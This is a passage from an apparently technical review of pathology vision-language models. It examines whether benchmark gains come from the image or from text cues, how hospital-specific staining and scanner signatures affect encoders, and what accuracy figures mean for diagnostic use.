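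General models have also beaten pathology encoders at judging which tissue images are more alike, a task related to but distinct from visual question answering. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026), six general VLMs, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, did better than encoders such as CONCH's successor when the images came from different slides or institutions. The two groups differed in method as well as training data, since the VLMs could consider the images together, whereas each encoder's answer depended on the distance between fixed vectors.

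Overlap between training and test data can distort all of these comparisons. MedMO-8B scored 99% on the OmniMedVQA questions when prompted, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that its training data overlapped with the test. New questions reduce this risk, at least for existing models. For *PathOPEN*, published in November 2026, Naeem and colleagues had two pathologists write new questions about 229 original images from 157 cases. The dataset is now public, so later models may be trained on it.

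## Whether better answers come from the image

A pathology model can outscore its general version without interpreting tissue better if it knows more medicine or has learned the habits of the people who write the questions. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the image. The model's accuracy on this test is its text-only accuracy, and the multimodal gain is its accuracy with the image minus its text-only accuracy, in percentage points. Current models answer many pathology questions from the text alone. It is much harder to tell whether medical training makes them rely less on the image, and the best-known evidence that it does is weaker than it appears.

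### Answering without looking

Some questions can be answered without the image. If a question asks which tumour a skin biopsy with keratin pearls shows, and the options are squamous cell carcinoma, melanoma, lymphoma and lipoma, anyone who knows that keratin pearls are a sign of squamous cell carcinoma can answer from the text. Wording unrelated to medicine can also help, as with the awkward phrasing of PathVQA questions whose answer is "no". The options may give clues too, if the right one tends to be longer or the writer put it under one letter more often than the others. If the question was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answer.

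Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found an extreme case of a model scoring well without the image. SlideChat, a VLM for whole slides, got 74.82% of 1,227 multiple-choice questions right with the slide and 74.41% without it. Giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference either. Before its pathology training, SlideChat's language model scored only 43.52% without slides, close to the 40.7% it would get by always choosing the most common letter. So about 31 points of SlideChat's accuracy came from patterns it had learned from the text of its training questions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat's score fell below that of always choosing the most common letter.

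Withholding the image is the most direct control, but a model may refuse to answer without one. A blank image, like the black ones Nourbakhsh and colleagues used in their radiology checks, keeps the usual input format but looks unlike anything the model normally receives. A mismatched image, taken from another question, shows real tissue, so the model should be less likely to refuse, but that tissue may push it towards a wrong answer. The same model can score quite differently on these three tests.

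### PathBind

The broadest comparison in pathology is in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, which introduced the PathBind question set in July 2026. The PathBind team tested 18 VLMs with and without images on five existing benchmarks: PathMMU, the yes/no questions of PathVQA and Quilt-VQA, and the pathology parts of OmniMedVQA and MedXpertQA. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without, compared with 32.2% for random choice, so it kept about half of its lead over guessing without images. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% with images and 46.9% without. The averages count PathMMU twice, for its small and full test sets, but counting it once would change Gemini's figures by less than half a point.

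The team then tried to assemble questions that do need the image. PathBind has 2,600 items in three parts:

- **Public questions (1,500).** The team started with all 13,139 questions from the five benchmarks and removed those that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly without the image, which left 8,590. They then removed those that at least three of five other language models got right, which left 6,356. Two pathologists reviewed these independently, and a more senior colleague helped to settle disagreements. They threw out 2,125 near-duplicates, 130 questions whose images contained revealing text and about 300 others, and chose the best of the rest. Their initial decisions agreed 94% of the time.
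- **Teaching atlas questions (600).** GPT-5.4 drafted 900 questions about images from a private atlas, and the pathologists corrected and selected them.
- **Marked regions (500).** Each image has a box around the structure that a short description refers to.

The team reports that all eight models it compared gained more from images on PathBind than on the original benchmarks. Part of this difference is a side effect of filtering. Removing the questions that models get right without an image also removes their lucky guesses and leaves behind questions whose wording misleads them. This lowers text-only scores even if the remaining questions depend on the image no more than before. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, averaged 22.6% without images on the filtered public questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

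*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter on a set of microscopy questions and found a stronger effect. It removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the about 20% expected from guessing among five options.

PathBind's filter also seems to have removed less than the team intended. It excluded any question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, so if the models had repeated their answers in the final test, their text-only scores on the 1,500 public questions would have added up to at most 100%. The scores average 49.8% and 55.1%, which add up to 104.9%. Either the models' text-only answers vary a good deal from run to run, or the filtering and the final test differed in some way.

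Memorised answers can't fully explain the high text-only scores, since the atlas questions were new and the atlas is private, yet Patho-R1 answered about 57% of them correctly without the image, compared with 36% of the filtered public questions. GPT-5.4 was instructed to make all four options plausible without the image, and pathologists checked the questions. But the atlas questions apparently didn't go through the two rounds of text-only filtering, and expert review alone evidently missed many clues in the text.

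### Patho-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL

PathBind's main example compares Patho-R1 with its general base model, Qwen2.5-VL. On PathMMU's small test set, Patho-R1 scored 63.1% with images and 47.8% without, a gain of 15.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.6% and 30.5%, a gain of 21.1 points. Pathology training raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images but by 17.3 without them. The model became better at answering without a matching improvement in its use of the image, and PathBind calls this the "domain training illusion." PathBind shares some authors with Patho-R1, and they had no obvious motive to understate the model's abilities.

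However, Patho-R1 had less room to improve. Suppose a model can answer a fraction *t* of the questions from the text, and the image allows it to answer a fraction *v* of the others. Its accuracy with images, *a*, is then:

a = t + (1 − t)v

Solving for *v* gives the gain divided by the room left above text-only accuracy:

v = (a − t) / (1 − t)

Patho-R1: 15.3 / (100 − 47.8) = 15.3 / 52.2 ≈ 29%

Qwen2.5-VL: 21.1 / (100 − 30.5) = 21.1 / 69.5 ≈ 30%

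By this measure, the image helped the two models about equally, so Patho-R1's smaller raw gain does not by itself show that it uses the image less. The calculation doesn't prove equal use either, because it assumes that adding the image never turns a correct text-only answer into a wrong one. The questions Patho-R1 gets wrong without the image may also be harder than those Qwen2.5-VL gets wrong without it.

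The team's own tests with blank and mismatched images are more informative. The table gives accuracy in percent on the same PathMMU questions, with each medical model directly below the general model the team paired it with.

| Model | Right image | No image | Blank image | Wrong image, same subset | Wrong image, other subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.0 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
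| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.0 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.3 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.6 | 35.1 | 9.0 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 57.5 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.1 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 44.6 | 43.6 |

Swapping in a wrong image from the same subset lowered Patho-R1's score by 18.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 17.1, so Patho-R1 depended slightly more on having the right image in this test. All four medical models lost more points than their general versions with either kind of wrong image. For Patho-R1 and HuatuoGPT-Vision, the difference was about two points or less. *Patho-R1* (2025) reports that the set has 1,139 questions, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that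 medical training weakened the models' use of images.

PathGen-LLaVA's results show why a no-image control isn't enough on its own. The model scored 11.4 points higher with the correct image than with no image, but only 5 to 6 points higher than with a wrong one, so about half of the apparent benefit came from having any tissue image at all. Blurring the images also reduced several models' accuracy only slightly, which suggests that these models either don't need fine nuclear detail for many of the questions or don't use it.

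### Where attention falls

An answer can depend on the image in general without depending on the structure that a pathologist would look at. To test for this, the PathBind team used the images with marked regions. They told each model to look at the image and locate the described structure, then extracted the attention weights between the words of the description and the image patches. After averaging the weights over the middle third of the model's layers and smoothing the resulting map, they took the 20% of pixels with the most attention as the attended region, *M*. They compared it with the pathologists' box, *B*, by intersection over union (IoU):

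IoU = area of overlap between M and B / total area covered by M or B

IoU is 100% if the two regions match exactly and 0% if they don't overlap. The next table shows IoU alongside the results on PathBind's 2,100 questions, averaged over eleven categories.

| Model | With image (%) | Text-only (%) | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ room left (%) | Attention IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.1 | 36.1 | 10.0 | 16 | 14.1 |
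| Quilt-LLaVA | 47.6 | 38.9 | 8.7 | 14 | 10.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.3 | 36.5 | 12.8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.8 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 31 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.7 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 23 | 12.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 52.7 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 28 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 29 | 19.7 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.6 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 33 | 15.0 |

Medical training raised accuracy in all four pairs. PathGen-LLaVA and HuatuoGPT-Vision also improved on every measure of image use in the table, though their IoU rose by only 1.2 and 1.6 points. Quilt-LLaVA did worse than its general version on all of them. Patho-R1 gained slightly fewer points from the image than its general version but closed more of the remaining gap. Its IoU was 4.7 points lower, and its attended region covered 15.4 points less of the marked boxes. On the five original benchmarks, only PathGen-LLaVA had a larger gain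 than its general version, by 0.9 points.

The IoU scores look dismal, but the scale is misleading. Half of the boxes cover less than 4.8% of the image, while the attended region always covers 20%. For a box of 4.8%, a model that attended to all of it would score at most:

4.8 / 20 = 24%

A region of that size placed at random would score about 4%, so Qwen2.5-VL's 19.7% is about five times what chance would give. The choice of 20% doesn't seem to affect which model does best. The team tested six models with regions from 5% to 40% of the image, and the ranking stayed the same.

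It is much less certain that attention shows what caused an answer. A region can receive a lot of weight without changing the output, and information from a region can reach the answer through words other than those in the description. The maps were also produced by instructing the model to locate something, so they may not match its attention when it answers a question. Qwen2.5-VL was explicitly trained to locate objects with boxes, which probably raised its IoU. This makes the comparison with the LLaVA models unfair, though the comparison with Patho-R1 is less so because Patho-R1 inherited the same training.

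A better way to find what causes an answer is to alter the image and see whether the answer changes. Two studies have done this with other kinds of medical image, so they are only indirect evidence about pathology. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial VLMs on colonoscopy images in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. The models correctly reported a lesion in 83% to 89% of the images that had one. After software erased the lesion and filled in the gap, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images. They reported a lesion in only 9% to 31% of images that had never had one, and in no blank image, so a test with blank images would have missed the problem. Traces of the editing may explain some of the false reports.

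Training on images with the lesions erased can reduce false detections, but it may also make a model miss real lesions. Gurram and colleagues trained a model this way and tested it on a new set of images. It falsely detected only 8.3% of the erased lesions, but it recognised 47.6% of the real ones, compared with 74.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. The answer should change only when the new X-ray has the opposite finding. Three VLMs changed about half of their correct answers when the finding was opposite and about a quarter when it was the same, so they were evidently using the image, but not reliably. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

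### Refusals and unusable answers

A model that refuses to answer gets no credit, which lowers its text-only accuracy and inflates its multimodal gain. The PathBind results show signs of this. Qwen2-VL scored 9.0% with blank images, far below the 23.4% expected from guessing, but around 35% with no image or a wrong one. It probably gave no usable answer to most of the blank-image questions.

Yes/no questions make the problem easier to spot, because guessing should get about half of them right. On PathVQA and Quilt-VQA, 24 of the 36 text-only scores are below 50%. Some are close enough to be chance, but Patho-R1's 43.0% and LLaVA-1.5-7B's 39.6% on PathVQA, which has 3,362 yes/no test questions, are not. If Patho-R1's valid answers were right half the time, the share of questions without a valid answer would be:

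1 − 43.0 / 50 = 14%

Forcing the model to guess on these questions would raise its text-only accuracy to 50% and cut its gain on PathVQA from 12.3 points to 5.3. The low score could also have another cause, such as wording that misleads the model. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* reports no refusal rates that could distinguish between these explanations. In the PathMMU example, Qwen2.5-VL scored about four points higher with a wrong image than with none, so refusals may account for a small part of its 21.1-point gain.

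Other studies confirm that non-answers can largely determine a text-only score. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of questions when it had no image and 38.4% when it had one. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma 4 refused every question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray. When the X-ray was replaced with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that used the image said "no" whenever they answered, so their scores depended only on how often they answered and how often "no" was correct.

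Asadi and colleagues report that when no image was supplied, leading models confidently described one anyway in over 60% of cases on average. GPT-5.1 also scored higher when the image was removed without notice than when the model was told it was missing and asked to guess. The PathBind team left its instructions unchanged in the text-only condition, so the models were still asked to describe what they saw. A different prompt might have given different text-only scores.

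### PathVQA without its images

In 2021, He and colleagues tested two systems on PathVQA without the images. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 49.2% for a transformer-based system and from 55.1% to 46.2% for one based on bilinear attention. They concluded that the images provide valuable information and that the systems had not just learned correlations between questions and answers. With 6,761 test questions, the drops are too large to be sampling error. But the transformer-based system kept 85% of its accuracy without the images. Guessing on the yes/no questions, which make up half of the set, would score only about 25% overall, so the text must contain many clues that the system could use.

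In *PathoJev*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a pathology model that avoids the problem of refusals because it always picks the most probable of the permitted answers. They trained it partly on PathVQA and tested it on the yes/no questions. The version with 9 billion weights scored 94.6% with images and 62.1% without. The version with 27 billion scored 95.1% with images and 86.2% without.

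A large gain from adding images doesn't prove that PathVQA's questions require them. The smaller and larger versions of the model score almost the same with images, but adding images gains the smaller one 32.5 points and the larger one only 8.9, because the larger one already got 86.2% from the same text alone. A large gain may only mean that a model performs poorly when an input it was trained with is missing.

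Without images, the smaller PathoJev model also scored 17.4 points lower on PathMMU's small test set and 21.2 points lower on Quilt-VQA's yes/no questions. It scored slightly higher without images on MedXpertQA's 90 pathology questions, which come with written case descriptions.

Accuracy can also hide an effect of the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 100 PathVQA questions, and it scored 62% with the right images, 62% with shuffled ones and 48% with blank ones. The difference between right and shuffled images has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the equal scores are only weak evidence that the right image doesn't improve accuracy. But shuffling changed the model's answer to 42% of the questions, which shows that the image affected its answers.

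Some newer questions seem to need the image. *PathScale-R1* (2026) describes a question set designed to require views of the same tissue at several magnifications. Five models averaged 64.8% with all the views, 47.5% with one and 27.8% with none.

Another approach is to use the same words for different slides, so that the answer can't be guessed from the text. For *PathoJev*, Zhang and colleagues collected 117,377 pairs of slides from different patients, each with a statement that was true of one slide and false of the other according to the pathology reports. A text-only model gave the higher probability to the right slide 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Both versions of PathoJev did so about 73% of the time, so they were clearly getting information from the tissue. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, because software derived them from the reports and nobody checked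 the individual statements.

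## Differences between hospitals that remain after pathology pretraining

A slide carries traces of the laboratory that prepared it, so a model's answer can depend on the image but not on the disease. Pathology encoders represent these traces strongly, and a simple classifier can often predict the hospital from their features more accurately than it can predict the diagnosis. Such differences between hospitals are a form of deployment shift, and pretraining on pathology images only partly protects against them.

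### What differs from one hospital to another

Laboratories preserve tissue for different lengths of time, cut it to different thicknesses and use different dye recipes. A thicker slice holds more dye and looks darker. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes sensitivity to such differences as a major barrier to using pathology models in practice. Scanners also differ in their optics, colour processing and image compression. The Camelyon slides came from five Dutch hospitals, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that three used the same scanner model and the other two each used a different one.

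The patients also differ. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* uses two American collections. In one, the average age is 51.5 and 52% of patients are Black, compared with 58.6 and 16% in the other. Some differences between the two sets of slides may therefore be biological, and a model shouldn't ignore those.

Labelling practice can also vary. One hospital's pathologists may call a lesion high-grade when another's would call it low-grade, or may base the diagnosis on extra stains that the model never receives. The same answer could then be marked correct at one hospital and wrong at the other, and a better encoder would not fix that.

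### How a hospital's signature leads to wrong predictions

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised learning rewards an encoder for representing whatever recurs in its training images, including technical artefacts. In DINOv2, for example, the student and teacher networks process crops of the same patch, which share a slice thickness, stain and scanner. Random recolouring hides some of these similarities, but any that remain can help the student match the teacher.

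A hospital's signature can mislead a classifier when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 cancerous and 100 normal slides, and hospital B supplies 100 cancerous and 900 normal ones. A classifier that labels everything from A as cancer and everything from B as normal is right 90% of the time, but it misses every cancer from B and labels every normal slide from A as cancer. It will do equally well on new slides from A and B if the mix stays the same, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem. At a third hospital, its predictions depend on whether the slides look more like A's or B's.

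BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a real case in which a model had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

### Two external tests with opposite results

Ma and colleagues tested the nine encoders from their PathVQA comparison, including their own GPFM, on classifying slides from outside hospitals, a task that involves no questions. For most encoders, they trained a small network to predict a diagnosis from a slide's frozen patch features, then applied it to the outside slides without further training.

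One task was to grade colon lesions as non-neoplastic, low-grade or high-grade. It had 3,300 training slides, 900 test slides from the same collection and 297 from an outside hospital. The other was to sort ovarian cancers into five subtypes, with 369 training slides, 104 test slides and 370 outside slides.

The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class, so every class counts equally however many slides it has. Random guessing gives 0.33 on the colon task and 0.20 on the ovarian task. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which Ma and colleagues obtained by redrawing the test slides at random 1,000 times.

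| Encoder | Colon, same collection | Colon, outside hospital | Ovary, same collection | Ovary, outside hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 0.922 (0.902–0.941) | 0.584 (0.541–0.629) | 0.487 (0.417–0.557) | 0.259 (0.225–0.295) |
| PLIP | 0.899 (0.878–0.920) | 0.776 (0.734–0.816) | 0.670 (0.596–0.748) | 0.351 (0.302–0.404) |
| Phikon | 0.946 (0.931–0.960) | 0.869 (0.832–0.909) | 0.731 (0.654–0.820) | 0.250 (0.215–0.285) |
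| UNI | 0.922 (0.902–0.941) | 0.917 (0.884–0.948) | 0.737 (0.661–0.814) | 0.267 (0.232–0.306) |
| CONCH | 0.933 (0.915–0.951) | 0.899 (0.858–0.935) | 0.841 (0.748–0.918) | 0.279 (0.233–0.328) |
| GPFM | 0.916 (0.895–0.934) | 0.925 (0.895–0.957) | 0.809 (0.717–0.888) | 0.276 (0.237–0.320) |

On colon lesions, ResNet-50 and UNI scored about the same on the original collection, but at the outside hospital ResNet-50 lost 34 points and UNI lost half a point. This is good evidence that a pathology encoder can make a system much more robust, although UNI also differs from ResNet-50 in architecture and training method. On ovarian cancer, every encoder fell close to chance outside the original collection. CONCH lost 56 points and GPFM lost 53. PLIP, the weakest pathology encoder on the original collection, scored highest on the outside data.

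The confidence intervals account for which test slides were sampled, but not for which outside hospital was chosen. UNI's score of 0.917 is therefore weak evidence of how it would score at a third hospital.

A strange stain or scanner at the outside hospital can't fully explain the ovarian result, because the same centre supplied the outside colon slides. There are several other possible causes:

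- **Amount of training data.** The colon task had about nine times as many training slides. The two rarest ovarian subtypes had only about 30 each.
- **Class mix.** High-grade serous carcinoma made up 42% of the original ovarian collection but 27% of the outside slides. Balanced accuracy adjusts for the mix in the test, but the classifier may still have learned to favour the commonest subtype when unsure.
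- **Scale.** The team cut patches 512 pixels wide at each slide's full resolution and shrank them to 224. A nucleus 7 micrometres wide would end up about 12 pixels wide if the scan had 0.25 micrometres per pixel, but only 6 at 0.5. If the two collections differ in resolution, nuclei would appear to change size.
- **Decision boundaries.** GPFM's AUC on the outside ovarian slides was 0.687, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so its features still carried some information about subtype. ResNet-50's AUC on the outside colon slides was 0.874. Part of each loss probably came from boundaries that no longer suited the new slides, and adjusting them with some local examples might recover it.

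The experiment doesn't separate these causes from one another or from differences in labelling. The colon task may also be easier. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* reports that most encoders scored close to the maximum at detecting colorectal tumours, even on slides from sources left out of training.

A third task, distinguishing three subtypes of kidney cancer, shows that a score on the original collection can be very misleading. Of the nine encoders, Phikon had the highest balanced accuracy on the original collection (0.964) and the lowest at the outside hospital (0.433). The original slides came from TCGA, and Phikon was also pretrained on TCGA slides.

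### Measuring the signature

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured hospital signatures directly. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches with the most similar features to each one. Their robustness index is:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

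An index above 1 means that cancer type influences the features more than the centre does. Of the ten pathology encoders evaluated, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier using UNI's features identified the centre correctly for 95.6% of patches and the cancer type for 71.3%. These two accuracies are not entirely comparable, since some patches may not show enough to identify the cancer.

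The errors were also linked to the hospitals the patches came from. With Phikon-v2, when a classifier based on similar patches confused breast and colon cancer, over 95% of the closest patches that misled it came from the same centre as the test patch. About 20% would be expected by chance.

De Jong later joined a larger team that built PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used it to test 20 encoders and found weaknesses in all of them. PathoROB has a different robustness index, which ignores neighbours that share both class and centre and those that share neither. With *SO* for neighbours of the same class from another centre, and *OS* for neighbours of another class from the same centre:

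RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 30 share both its class and its centre, 5 share only the class, 10 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The older index is (30 + 5) / (30 + 10) = 0.88, which makes class and centre look nearly balanced. The newer index is 5 / (5 + 10) = 0.33, which shows the centre's influence much more clearly. The two scales aren't interchangeable, and the newer one has a maximum of 1.

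*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark paper, reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of pretraining data. When the PathoROB work appeared in a journal in June 2026, BIFOLD reported that the models' features identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. Large models with varied training data did best, as did models trained on images and text together. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its own encoders were the most robust of those it compared. Aignostics, which developed the encoders, also helped create PathoROB.

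Grisi and colleagues found that the newer index can't score a patch whose nearest neighbours include neither *SO* nor *OS* patches. On the Camelyon data, this excluded more than half of the patches for every encoder, and different encoders were therefore tested on different patches. Their alternative finds the five nearest patches of each kind, however far away they are, and compares the average distances. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are closer.

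The table gives some of their Camelyon results. The first two numeric columns show balanced accuracy, first for telling tumour from normal tissue and then for identifying the hospital.

| Encoder | Tumour (%) | Hospital (%) | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5 |
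| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9 | 99.0 | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47.0 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1 |
| GPFM | 95.5 | 99.9 | 0.034 | −0.10 | 75.3 |
| Phikon | 95.5 | 100.0 | 0.009 | −0.20 | 90.5 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

DINOv2-B, which was pretrained only on photographs, was the worst of these encoders at recognising tumours but had a better margin than UNI, GPFM or Phikon. Pathology pretraining seems to have made those three encoders better at recognising both the disease and the hospital. However, the encoders differ in many other ways, and GPFM's pretraining included Camelyon slides.

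The rankings were similar on two other datasets, with correlations of about 0.9, so they aren't specific to Camelyon. But they don't predict the external results of Ma and colleagues well. CONCH has a far better margin than GPFM, yet it did no better on ovarian cancer and much worse on the external kidney slides, where it scored 0.560 and GPFM scored 0.759. The margin may be more useful for predicting failures caused by shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy when classifiers could learn the hospital as a shortcut. Hospitals can also differ in their patients, labels or magnification, which these tests aren't designed to measure.

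### Attempts at repair

Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a reference. It is simple, but it doesn't correct differences in sharpness or compression, and it may remove colour that matters for diagnosis. Colour augmentation recolours training images at random so that the model learns to rely less on exact shades. It has a similar drawback, since Kang and colleagues found that strong recolouring made models slightly worse at outlining nuclei. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to an existing encoder and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

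Including varied slides in the training set may be the easiest remedy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* deliberately varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours. The models UNI2-h, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well despite this variation, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

Another approach removes hospital information from the features after the encoder has produced them. The simplest version subtracts each hospital's average feature vector. This works well if the hospitals have the same mix of diagnoses, but otherwise it also removes part of the disease signal. Suppose cancer shifts the features by *D*, the difference between two laboratories shifts them by *H*, and 80% of patches from the first hospital are cancerous but only 20% from the second. The difference between the hospitals' averages is then:

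H + (0.8 − 0.2)D = H + 0.6D

Subtracting the averages removes the unwanted *H*, but it also makes cancers from the two hospitals differ by 0.6*D* when they should look the same. For a similar reason, de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove a hospital's influence afterwards without introducing bias. Kömen and colleagues report that similar corrections considerably reduced the risk of serious errors but didn't eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that accuracy still dropped between centres even with both feature correction and stain normalisation.

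The largest improvements in the robustness index have come from changing the encoder itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced a method called SPECTRA. It uses images of the same 46 types of tissue with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, with three of the stains and two of the scanners kept for testing. In training, the encoder sees a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same location among 900 other tiles. Those tiles all share a different combination, so the encoder can't use stain or scanner to choose between them.

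SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index for all seven encoders tested, for example from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.757 to 0.907 for UNI2-h. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The results on 38 separate slide-classification tasks are more convincing, with the average AUC rising by 0.009 to 0.038 for every encoder.

However, the predicted probabilities became less reliable on average for four of the seven encoders. Scores on one set of TCGA patches also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. Each site code in TCGA belongs to a single hospital and cancer type, so the encoders may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores. They may equally have lost useful biological information, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

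A company's fine-tuning method gave similar results in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raising the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the Camelyon patches clustered partly by hospital, with no relation to whether the tissue was cancerous. Afterwards, they clustered mostly by whether the tissue was cancerous, although the method had used no slides from those hospitals. The older Phikon improved much less and reached only 0.244 on Camelyon. As of September 2026, the company hadn't published the details needed to repeat the procedure.

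### What this implies for question answering

None of these studies compares a pathology VQA system's answers at the hospitals it was trained on with its answers at a new hospital. The closest result is from radiology. Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026), in *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, pretrained a model to fill in hidden parts of images and text while keeping its features stable across different sources of data. It reached 78.9% in a cross-domain test on VQA-RAD, 3.8 points more than the best competing method. This suggests that pretraining for robustness can help with medical questions, but X-rays and CT scans have no stains, so the test could not cover staining differences between hospitals.

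The evidence that pathology VQA has the same weakness is therefore indirect. The concern is still reasonable, because systems such as PathChat pass features from a pathology encoder to a language model, and those features may include a hospital signature. Fine-tuning could then link the signature to the answers that were common at that hospital.

The size of the effect could differ from that in slide classification. Questions that a model can answer from the text alone won't become harder when the stain changes, so total accuracy may hide much of the loss. Suppose accuracy with images falls from 70% at the training hospital to 60% at a new one, while text-only accuracy stays at 50%. Total accuracy falls by only a seventh, but the gain from using images falls by half, from 20 points to 10. To detect this, researchers would need to ask comparable questions at both hospitals, with and without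 the images.

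## What benchmark gains mean for diagnostic use

Before a laboratory relies on a VQA system for diagnosis, it needs to know how often the system is wrong about each disease, and its pathologists need a way to tell which answers to doubt. Average benchmark accuracy provides neither. Medical pretraining can reduce errors, but the laboratory can only find out how many remain by testing the system on cases like its own.

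### A yes/no question about a rare disease

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a disease that a test correctly calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without it that the test correctly calls negative. Suppose a VQA system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease that is present in 2% of cases. For 1,000 cases, its answers would be:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
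|---|---|---|---|
| System answers "yes" | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| System answers "no" | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system answers 90% of both positive and negative cases correctly. In 1,000 cases of which 20 are positive, it would give 18 true and 98 false positives, so only about 16% of its positive answers would be right. On a benchmark with 500 positive and 500 negative cases, it would give 450 true and 50 false positives, so 90% of its positive answers would be right. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings. PathVQA's yes/no questions are balanced in the same way as this benchmark.

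Accuracy can make a useless system look good when a disease is rare. If 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 patients had the disease, a system that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate but miss all 20. The same system would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

Better features would help, but most positive answers would still be wrong even if sensitivity and specificity both rose to 95%. Among 1,000 cases, 20 of them positive, the system would give 19 true positives and 49 false positives, so 28% of its positive answers would be right. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, no pathology encoder raised yes/no accuracy on PathVQA by more than 2.2 points over ResNet-50. For 90% of positive answers to be right with sensitivity still at 90%, the system could give only two false positives in the 980 negative cases, a specificity of about 99.8%.

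The negative answers look much better, with 882 of 884 correct. That might be accurate enough for choosing which slides a pathologist reads first, but it isn't accurate enough for leaving slides unread, because the two missed patients are a tenth of all those with the disease.

### Error rates for individual diseases

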